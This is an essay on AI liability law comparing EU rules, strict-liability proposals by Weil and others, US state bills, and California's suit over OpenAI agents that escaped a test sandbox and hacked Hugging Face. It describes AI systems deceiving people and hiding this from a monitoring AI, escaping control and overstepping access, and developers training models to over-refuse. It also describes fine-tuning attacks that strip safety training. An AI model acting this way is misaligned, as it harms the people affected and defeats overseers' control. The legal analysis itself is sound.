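The applicants in Case A have a better option under the EU's ban on age discrimination in hiring. The ban covers indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

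Getting those facts is still hard. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether or why the employer had hired someone else. But it added that a national court could count an employer's refusal to give any information as evidence of discrimination. *Danfoss* (1989) may help more with opaque software. There, the court held that an employer with a completely opaque pay system had to prove the system was fair once a worker showed that women earned less on average. An applicant could argue that the same rule should apply to an opaque hiring tool that passes fewer older people, though they would still need the pass rates.

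The employer is the natural defendant in these cases. National law usually determines whether the applicants can also sue the vendor, and whether an employer that pays compensation can recover anything from the vendor. Borrowers have less protection than job applicants, because EU law bans race and sex discrimination in services such as lending but has no equivalent general ban on age discrimination, though some countries have their own.

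Data protection law sometimes applies directly to the vendor. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a company that produces a score is itself making an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. This is close to the theory that let Derek Mobley sue Workday. To get compensation, a person must prove a breach of data protection law and the resulting damage. An unfavourable score is not in itself a breach.

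### Should victims have a single party to sue?

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommends a simpler approach in which one "operator" would be strictly liable for harm from each high-risk AI system. The operator would be whoever controls the system and profits from it, typically the last business to deal with the victim. It would owe full compensation unless an extraordinary outside event caused the harm. It could recover money from other firms in the supply chain, buy insurance and raise its prices. The study gives its author's opinion, not Parliament's official position.

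Bertolini thinks both of the Commission's directives failed to address the main problem. The Product Liability Directive still makes victims prove a defect, and its defence for undiscoverable defects brings back something like fault. He thought the AI Liability Directive was so complicated, and offered so little benefit, that keeping it unchanged would have been worse than withdrawing it.

In 2020, Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, but its version allowed several operators to be jointly and severally liable. Bertolini objects that a court would first have to work out whose part of the system had failed, which is what victims struggle to prove. If every operator were liable regardless, each would have to insure against the whole loss. He would prefer holding a single operator liable, though he also accepts making both the provider and the deployer liable.

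He also rejects the caps in Parliament's version, which limited compensation for deaths and injuries to €2 million per incident. If an accident killed 30 people, that would leave about €67,000 per death.

Under Bertolini's system, the employer in Case A would have to compensate the applicants whether or not it was at fault. It could then pursue the vendor, and could do so more easily than a rejected applicant because it has a contract with the vendor and can combine many claims about the same flaw. But the employer, as the last business in the chain, may be the poorest. If it went bankrupt, the applicants would also need a right to sue the vendor.

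The system fits Case B badly. The small firm's product isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so the strict rule wouldn't apply. Even if it did, liability would fall on the attacker, who controlled the AI during the attack and can't pay.

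## Should frontier developers be strictly liable for catastrophes?

Under Bertolini's proposal, the cost of Case B would fall on the attacker, who has no money. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would make the company that trained the model pay, even if it had been careful. None of the three state frontier laws does this, and some bills would instead protect developers from lawsuits.

### Weil's argument

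A model developer collects the revenue from a powerful model, while strangers bear much of the risk that it will, for example, help terrorists build a biological weapon. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and their textbook remedy is to make whoever creates it pay. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) compares two ways of doing that, taxes and liability. Governments can tax carbon because they know roughly how much damage a tonne does, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Nobody knows how much risk a given AI training run adds, so a tax on it would be guesswork. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace to a particular system and the companies behind it, which makes liability more practical than a tax.

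Weil argues that negligence doesn't go far enough, because a developer that follows established safety practices owes nothing, even if it might have reduced the risk by inventing a better method. A court can hardly rule that a reasonable company would have invented one. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for such methods.

American law already imposes strict liability for a few "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are a person hit by rubble from blasting and a person whose hand is bitten off by a neighbour's pet tiger. Both can claim damages even if the defendant took reasonable care, because blasting and keeping tigers are uncommon and remain very risky even when done carefully. Weil thinks frontier AI development is similar.

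Strict liability alone can't deal with the largest disasters. If a model caused $1 trillion in harm, the developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might be no working courts. Weil therefore wants developers to pay earlier, when a system does limited damage in a way that suggests it could have done far more.

### Making developers pay for near misses

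Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million.

The same system might have evaded its supervisors for a more ambitious purpose. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe too large to compensate, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is then $2 billion. Weil would divide that sum among the 100 participants as punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss). Each would get $20 million on top of the $100,000.

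This calculation gives the right incentive only if a near miss was certain. If the developer saw a one-in-ten chance of a smaller failure coming to light first, a $2 billion award would cost it only $200 million on average. The award would have to be $20 billion to make the developer take full account of the risk. That might bankrupt the developer, which is the problem Weil set out to avoid.

A developer might also prevent small failures without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Better checks on recruitment, for example, would have protected the trial's participants but wouldn't stop a system from deceiving its monitors in another job. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

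The legal obstacles are serious. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and victims could rarely prove either here. Courts also resist punitive awards many times larger than the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards much above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the Constitution, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. Weil points out that some precedents allow high ratios and that legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but they can't override the constitutional limit.

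The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. If it settled on 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate when they decide how strict to be, and that they have to make it before there is any failure to learn from.

Compulsory insurance might work better. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that legislatures require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer or its investors to bear the risk couldn't deploy the model. The developer would pay for the risk through its premiums without waiting for a near miss. The paper also discusses sending part of any punitive damages to an AI safety fund.

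The punitive damages do nothing if the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself. Weil concedes that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. The OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's database is some evidence that warnings come first, though one incident can't show that they usually will.

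### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute published its bill in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The bill includes the strict liability that Weil wants but not the punitive damages. It would apply to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (each state can choose its own threshold) and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A frontier model is one that can work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause a catastrophe.

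Case B probably qualifies. If only $600 million of the $2 billion is property damage and the rest is lost sales, the attack falls short of the bill's $1 billion property threshold, but it still counts as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It is less clear whether businesses that lost only sales could recover anything, because the bill gives a claim to "any person suffering catastrophic harm" without listing the kinds of loss that count.

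Under the bill, a hundred deaths also count as a catastrophe if one developer's models cause them within twelve months, even in unrelated incidents. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might cause that many deaths through bad medical advice alone.

Under the bill, victims would have to prove that the model caused their harm, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims can't prove defects or carelessness when only a few companies have access to the evidence. The developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

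The developer could still argue about causation. The bill covers harm "caused by" a model, and in Case B a person decided to commit the crime. The institute's summary lists help with a bioweapon as an example of catastrophic harm, so the institute clearly means to include misuse. A legislature that agreed would do well to add "or materially enabled by", a phrase that appears in the Illinois bill to shield developers.

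If several frontier developers contributed to a model, they would be jointly and severally liable. Suppose one company trained the model in Case B, a second frontier developer made it better at hacking, and a court attributes 60% of the harm to the first. The victims could collect the whole $2 billion from the second company, which could then claim $1.2 billion from the first.

The new liability wouldn't apply to deployers, firms that build products on the model, resellers, cloud providers, end users or universities, unless they belong to the same corporate group as the developer. Other laws would still apply to them, so the small firm in Case B could face a negligence claim. The Future of Life Institute's companion bill on product liability, by contrast, would authorise joint and several liability across the AI value chain.

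Frontier developers also couldn't use contracts to pass the cost on. The bill voids any promise by "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a frontier developer for this liability. Read literally, that includes insurance policies, because an insurer promises to indemnify its customer. A court would probably avoid that reading, but the model bill should have an exception for insurance, as Colorado's law does. Otherwise it might ban the insurance that Weil wants to make compulsory.

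The bill would help the victims of Case B far more than existing law does. It would do less about the largest disasters, because it requires no insurance and imposes no extra damages for near misses.

### Would deployers take less care?

Deployers control precautions that developers don't, and exempting deployers from strict liability might make them careless. Negligence law would still apply to them, but victims with an easy claim against a rich developer have little reason to spend years proving that a small firm was at fault. The bill gives a liable developer a right of contribution only against other developers. Any claim against a careless deployer would depend on the state's general law, and the developer couldn't secure an indemnity in advance.

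This hardly matters for the small firm in Case B, because it can raise only $5 million and the developer can make identity checks a condition of access.

A large electricity company that lets an AI agent run its grid unsupervised is different, because it could pay billions in damages and knows its own equipment far better than the developer does. A simple amendment would help by letting the developer recover a share of the damages from any deployer whose negligence contributed to the harm. Victims would still need to sue only the developer, and wealthy deployers would have a stronger reason to be careful.

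### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers pay all the costs of their models when they receive only some of the benefits. Suppose a developer can offer a tool that finds security flaws in software. The tool would earn the developer $50 million and benefit other people by $500 million. It would create a 5% chance of an attack that does $2 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million. The expected net benefit to society is $450 million, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $50 million, so it won't offer the tool. Under negligence, a court could count the benefits to everyone else and find the release reasonable.

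Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market in this way. Liability could also lead AI developers to withhold individual answers. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine might train its model to refuse questions about those doses, though most people who ask have good reasons.

Weil answered a version of this objection in 2024, in a reply to an article by Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung. If AI has benefits that developers can't charge for, Weil would have governments reward those benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes instead of letting developers impose risks on strangers. In the example, any subsidy above $50 million would make the tool worth offering. Ramakrishnan replies that the subsidy would have to be tied to that tool. A developer given a general grant would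 still lose $50 million by offering the tool, and no government could set a price on every useful thing a general-purpose model does.

Ramakrishnan has the better argument about everyday uses. The objection is weaker against strict liability that covers only catastrophes, because most uses of a model carry no such risk. It still applies to hacking and biology, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Under the institute's twelve-month rule, the objection might also apply to medical advice.

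Courts hold people who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, strictly liable, but they have generally refused to extend that liability to people who sell dangerous things. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* also rules it out for activities in common use, and training powerful models is becoming more common. A legislature could override both rules, but Ramakrishnan thinks it would struggle to define which model abilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack infrastructure without human help seems to qualify, but the ability to find flaws in software, whether complex or simple, is harder to classify. Drawing that line requires weighing risks against benefits, as negligence law already does. The institute's bill avoids most of this difficulty because liability under it depends mainly on how much harm occurred.

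In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law can't cover harm from behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent, because there was no reasonable precaution to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no AI company that had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was unpreventable. OpenAI, for example, is defending the suit over Adam Raine's death by arguing that it tested the model thoroughly.

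That answers Weil where the danger was large and obvious. But if the risk looked small compared with the benefits, a jury could decide that releasing the model was reasonable, and the victims would get nothing from the developer. The disagreement between Weil and Ramakrishnan is over who should bear the loss in that case.

**When the developer can't pay.** Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence can give a developer a better reason to be careful when the possible harm far exceeds its assets. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion might cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The expected costs work out as follows:

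| Safety programme | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost if courts accept the programme as reasonable care | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | Not accepted | $4 billion |
| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | $60 million | $10 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
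| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. If courts apply negligence and require the advanced one, it chooses that, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than the basic programme's expected cost of $60 million, which includes a 1% chance of losing everything. This supports Ramakrishnan. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, a purely self-interested developer would choose the basic one again, because complying would cost $200 million. Neither rule then makes it spend enough, which supports adding Weil's compulsory insurance or the regulation that Ramakrishnan wants.

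Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem that a developer's own tests for dangers give evidence to its opponents. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence that a company knew about a danger can still lead to punitive damages. Victims would also still have to prove that the model caused the harm, so a strictly liable developer gains if that is hard to prove. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps logs that might show an attacker used it, while one that publishes the weights may have no such record. A jury in a negligence case could hold the riskier kind of release against the developer, but under ordinary strict liability the reason for the release makes no difference.

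Weil, by contrast, expects strict liability to encourage research into better precautions. Both effects are probably real, since a developer gains from discovering a danger it can fix cheaply but may prefer not to document one it can't. Weil's plan leaves room for regulation where liability falls short, so it would be compatible with the oversight by government bodies or independent experts that Ramakrishnan wants.

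### Ball's alternative

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, worries more that lawsuits could harm innovation. In the early 2025 Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball argues that American software has flourished partly because its makers are hard to sue, but doubts that AI companies can count on this for much longer. One compromise would have developers accept a regulator in return for immunity or firm limits on liability. Another would protect companies that met industry best practices. A start-up that believed it had a safer method could ignore those practices and risk being sued without that protection.

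Ball also sketches a contract-based system in which AI would negotiate terms between a developer and each business customer. A developer might agree to cover more of a florist's risk than a hospital's. The contracts could provide compensation for outsiders, and participating AI companies would be immune from tort claims. Ball accepts that this wouldn't suit catastrophes. It wouldn't work in Case B, because the victims had no contract with anyone and the attacker wouldn't have honored one.

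Ball doubts that liability alone does much to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. If that is right, it is a strong objection to the institute's bill, which makes developers pay only after a disaster, but a weaker one to compulsory insurance, since managers can't ignore a premium they have to pay every year.

For catastrophes, Ball suggests technical standards with a safe harbour, or eventually collective insurance like the nuclear industry's. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what nuclear operators owed for an accident and required them to insure up to that limit, which in effect left the public with the rest of the risk. Weil rejects that model for AI because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe without the threat of unlimited damages, but nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI system safe. Weil wants developers to keep bearing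 the risk of the worst outcomes so that they try to find out how.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use AI in their work. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's uses and limitations, and a specification of how the model should behave. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, the developer could leave only trade secrets unrelated to safety out of the specification, and would have to give written reasons for doing so.

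The RISE Act's protection for AI developers wouldn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud, and developers would have to update their documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a significant fault, according to Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, Senator Cynthia Lummis's office (2025) denies that the bill creates blanket immunity and stresses that professionals would still have to check the AI's output.

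The RISE Act is mostly about routine harm. It wouldn't protect the developer in Case B, because the attacker isn't a professional serving a client. It might apply if an engineer relied on AI to design a dam and the dam burst. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors, and the bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. The bill will lapse when Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

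The Illinois bill, SB 3444, specifically addresses catastrophes. Camryn Cutinello, who covered a hearing on it, describes it as an OpenAI initiative. Anthropic opposed it, and Fortune (2026) quotes a company representative calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

Under a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer would not be liable for a catastrophe it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on its tests. The protocol would need only a high-level summary of its main elements, and the developer could redact trade secrets. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for this exemption by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

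The liability shield would apply to incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. Perversely, if a carelessly released model helped someone make a chemical weapon, the developer might owe damages for 99 casualties but nothing for 100.

The shield also wouldn't cover Case B if the attacker directed the attack throughout. Apart from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it covers only criminal conduct that a model carries out without meaningful human intervention. The developer would therefore be better protected if its model had attacked the infrastructure by itself.

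The bill has stalled. The Illinois Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 after repeated extensions of its deadline, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and BillTrack50 showed no further action by July.

The best argument for bills like these is that a developer with immunity has less to fear from publishing what it finds, which would ease Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure. But immunity also removes a reason to fix the problems it finds. California, New York and Illinois have all required large developers to publish safety frameworks without granting them immunity, so the public would get little in return for the immunity in SB 3444. Although Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree with each other, neither thinks that careless developers should generally escape liability.

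Congress might limit what states can do in either direction. *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Such a ban might well block the institute's bill, because that bill declares the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Kevin Frazier, an AI law scholar, has defended federal preemption, arguing that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers, but Weil disputes this.

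### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Punitive damages for near misses might work if small failures usually come before large ones; otherwise, insurance and regulation matter more. State and EU laws now require incident reports, which should help show which is the case, provided developers report near misses as well as disasters.

The effect of liability on safety spending is also an empirical question. Researchers could compare what developers spend on testing before and after a state changes its rules, but the comparison would be rough because the same model is usually sold in every state. They could also study other industries. If strictly liable chemical companies test their products less than similar companies under negligence rules, that would support Ramakrishnan's view. The benefits that developers can't charge for are harder to measure, particularly for tools that a company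 never releases because it fears being sued.

Evidence cannot settle whether a careful developer should pay when its model helps a criminal do $2 billion in damage, because that is a question of values. Ramakrishnan mostly leaves the question aside, partly because both the law and ordinary morality give conflicting answers, and partly because preventing enormous harms may matter more than fairness between the two sides in a lawsuit.

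The tool that finds security flaws raises a similar question. It makes society $450 million better off on average, but there is a 5% chance that a particular group of people loses $2 billion. Some would accept that risk because society still gains on average, and others wouldn't unless someone compensated the victims. A public compensation fund would make the choice easier because victims could recover their losses and the developer could still release the tool. But taxpayers would then bear a risk that a private company created, and whether that is fair is also a question of values.

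## Who is responsible when the two roles blur?

Customers retrain models, developers lose track of models they have published, agents do things nobody asked for, and developers sometimes run models they have never sold. Yet both sides of the argument over strict liability assume there is a single developer that everyone can identify.

### When the deployer changes the system

Suppose a warehouse company rents an office assistant that a vendor built on a general-purpose model. Training the model took 2 × 10^26 computing operations. The vendor offers the assistant for drafting documents and lets customers fine-tune it (train it further), but its terms forbid using it for hiring. The company fine-tunes it on ten years of hiring records, which takes about 10^21 operations, and uses it to rank applicants for forklift jobs anyway.

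The assistant marks down older applicants. It also gives a high score to someone who can't drive a forklift, and after the company hires him he injures a visiting lorry driver. Four current tests and one from a failed bill give different answers about who is now responsible for the assistant:

| Law | The firm that made the change takes over if | Does the warehouse company take over? |
|---|---|---|
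| Colorado SB 26-189 | It deliberately changes the system in a way that materially changes its use | Yes, though only as deployer |
| AI Act, Article 25 | It puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose | Yes |
| European Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | The change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model | No |
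| Revised Product Liability Directive | It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee, increases the danger, and does so outside the maker's control | Probably |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | The fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million | No |

Under Colorado's statute, an earlier developer is no longer responsible once an unaffiliated firm changes the system's purpose, so the vendor owes the older applicants nothing under the fault rule. The warehouse company isn't a developer either, because the definition excludes firms that build a tool for internal purposes and don't offer it to others for such decisions. It is still the deployer, and since nobody else shares the fault, it should owe the applicants the full damages. If it sold the modified assistant to other warehouses, it would also be a developer.

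Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar effect. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk purpose, so once the high-risk duties apply, the company becomes the system's provider and takes on the vendor's duties as well as its own. Normally the original provider would have to cooperate and give the new one the information it needs. But a provider doesn't have to hand over the documentation if it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, as this vendor's terms did. The company would have to document and test a system whose inner workings it can't inspect, without the vendor's help. That may be fair, since the company ignored the terms, but it doesn't make the assistant safer.

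The two laws diverge when a deployer changes a tool but keeps using it for the same purpose. Suppose the employer in Case A fine-tunes the vendor's hiring tool on its own past hires, and the gap between older and younger applicants widens. Under Colorado's test, the vendor remains a developer because the tool still screens applicants, and a court divides the fault. Under the AI Act, the employer becomes the provider if the vendor's original assessment didn't foresee the change and the change affects whether the tool complies. The vendor can remain the provider by planning for such retraining in its assessment, as a vendor whose tools learn from each customer's workforce would have to do.

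The Commission's July 2025 guidelines deal with the model, not the product built on it. The threshold here is a third of 2 × 10^26, or about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. The warehouse company used less than a sixty-thousandth of that, so the model developer remains the model's only provider. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure has to use a substitute threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Many developers keep their training figures secret, which in this example would lower a customer's threshold to a twentieth of what it would otherwise be.

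SB 1047 also used a count of operations, but its purpose was to keep the original developer responsible. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent their models and any derivatives from causing critical harm. Derivatives would have included copies fine-tuned by someone else, unless the fine-tuning passed both thresholds in the table. In that case, whoever did the fine-tuning would also have become a developer. A firm that spent $20 million and 4 × 10^25 operations modifying the model in the example would have passed both of California's thresholds but not the Commission's.

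Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that covering only the most expensive, large-scale models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53, enacted the following year, has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the law adds the computing used for retraining to the total. Read broadly, this could make a firm that lightly modifies someone else's frontier model a frontier developer, which the legislature probably didn't intend.

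Counting operations works badly when a small change is dangerous. In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. If the small firm in Case B did something similar, its change would fall far below the Commission's threshold. SB 1047 would have left responsibility with the model developer. That makes sense if the developer could have made its safeguards harder to remove, but less sense if no known method would have worked.

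The Product Liability Directive handles this case better, because its test depends partly on danger. Where EU safety rules define a substantial change for a product, courts use that definition. Otherwise they consider whether the change was unforeseen and whether it created or increased a hazard. A firm that removes safeguards could therefore count as a manufacturer, however little computing it used. It would have a defence if its change didn't affect the part of the product that had the defect.

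The original maker can still be liable for a defect that existed when it released the product. It may also be responsible for the change, because the Directive treats a modification as within the maker's control if the maker authorises or consents to it. In the warehouse example, the vendor sold fine-tuning as a feature but prohibited this use of it. Whether that amounts to consent is unclear, so the injured lorry driver should sue both firms. The rejected applicants can't claim under the Directive.

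### When the developer publishes the weights

A developer that sells access to its model can cut off a customer who removes the safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall them, correct a fault in every copy or find out who has one.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. A developer that releases weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later deployment or derivative of the model, for five years after the release. Suppose a developer publishes a model on 1 March 2027, a hobbyist removes its safeguards in 2029, and someone uses the hobbyist's version to attack a power grid in January 2032. The developer would owe compensation if the harm was foreseeable, but apparently not if the attack came in April 2032, after the five years had ended. The victims of the January attack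 would have six years from discovering their injury to sue.

A foreseeability condition would rarely protect the developer from liability in this example. Anyone who publishes a capable model knows that people will try to remove its safeguards, and a developer that has tested its model for hacking ability knows roughly what they could then do with it. The condition matters more when a derivative gains an ability the original never had, for example because someone retrained it on specialised biological data. A court would then have to decide how much of that improvement the developer should have expected, which would bring back some of the arguments about fault that strict liability was supposed to remove.

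For open releases, the bill restricts liability to foreseeable catastrophic harm and sets a five-year limit. Neither restriction applies to a developer that keeps its model on its own servers, which would be liable for all catastrophic harm it causes. This difference might be fair, since a closed developer can withdraw an ageing model and a developer that has released its model openly can't. It could also tempt a developer to publish an old model just to start the five-year period.

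Opponents of such rules worry most that some developers would stop publishing their models. In July 2026, more than 30 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed an open letter warning that restricting open-weight models would concentrate AI capability in too few hands (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*). The letter wasn't about the institute's bill, and liability wouldn't ban open-weight models. But a company that gives its model away earns nothing from most of the people who use it, so it has no obvious way to pay for insurance against what they do. Ramakrishnan's objection that developers receive only part of a model's benefits is strongest for such companies.

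Liability can make a developer more careful before it releases a model, even though it can't do so once the developer no longer controls the model. Before release, the developer could test what the model does without its safeguards, leave dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to publish. If publication can't be undone, there is a good case for making the developer consider all the harm that could follow before it publishes. Negligence law could partly achieve this too, but victims would have to prove that the release was careless.

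The objection about foreign developers is harder to answer. An American state can make a local company pay, but it would struggle to collect billions from one with no American assets, and an attacker can download either company's model. If the bill's only effect were to drive careful local developers out of open publishing, researchers would lose a lot, with little effect on attackers. How much this matters depends on how good the foreign models are.

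The five-year limit is also somewhat arbitrary. An attacker in 2032 would probably have access to better models than one published in 2027, so the older model might contribute little to the harm. But if that model could help someone make a biological weapon when it was published, it still could five years later.

### When an agent does something neither firm chose

*Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and at one point proposed to deliver products in person. A later version ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Neither Anthropic nor the newspaper wanted these outcomes. The article argues from these incidents that the AI Act depends on clearly separate roles and fairly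 stable risks, and that both assumptions are more likely to fail when a system plans its own actions.

The losses in the experiment were trivial. Suppose instead that an agent like this one ordered spoiled food for a machine in California, and a customer who ate it fell ill and lost $100,000. California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI. It applies to any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, which here means the model developer, the vendor and the business running the machine. Without the law, all three could have blamed the software, and the customer might have had nobody to sue.

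AB 316 leaves every other defence in place. It expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of any other person or entity. A developer can't argue that the agent acted autonomously when it bought the food, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have predicted that the agent would ignore the supplier's expiry dates. The two arguments may sound much the same to a jury, so judges will have to work out how to distinguish them.

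The statute also doesn't help a court divide fault between the firms. The business could argue that the developer trained a model that was easy to deceive, and the developer could reply that the business gave the model a budget and never checked its purchases. A jury that believed both might split the $100,000 evenly, but a 90/10 split in either direction would be just as consistent with AB 316. Under the statute, jurors shouldn't assign the AI a share of the fault, because it is not a person or entity.

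Both firms could also avoid liability. AB 316's ban on blaming the agent changes nothing in Weil's phishing example, because neither the user nor the developer needs that defense. The similar ban in the institute's model bill does more because it comes with strict liability.

### When the developer is the only user

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models and built the system that ran them, and it was using that system for its own purposes, with no customer or vendor involved. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets.

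When a company both builds and uses an AI system, responsibility is easier to assign under hiring law because there is no one else to blame. An employer that builds its own screening tool is still a deployer under Colorado's statute, and it still owes applicants the same duty under discrimination law. The case is harder under the frontier laws because many of their duties begin when a developer releases a model to others or when something terrible happens.

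California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. According to KQED, developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was still strong but the work wasn't done. SB 53 has some rules on internal use. Huxiu argues that internal risk assessments and, in Illinois, yearly outside audits will indirectly regulate what happens before release.

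On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court under two older and much more general laws. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

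California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safely it tested them. The state says the company removed protections during experiments, broke its own policies, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes a further allegation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details. No court has ruled on these claims.

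Bonta rejects the idea that the agents went "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". AB 316 would probably prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents, although it refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which here is the state. OpenAI can still dispute foreseeability, which may be why the complaint covers the company's own past warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks at such length.

The nuisance claim is the more ambitious of the two. Nuisance law began with problems such as blocked roads and foul smells, but in 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable under it for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew the danger. Their knowledge was essential to the ruling, and Bonta likewise claims that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI can reply that a break-in at one company is a private injury and that it has since fixed the problem, leaving nothing to abate. The state answers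 that the testing continues and threatens anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the alleged danger. It also wants the return of any money or property OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI.

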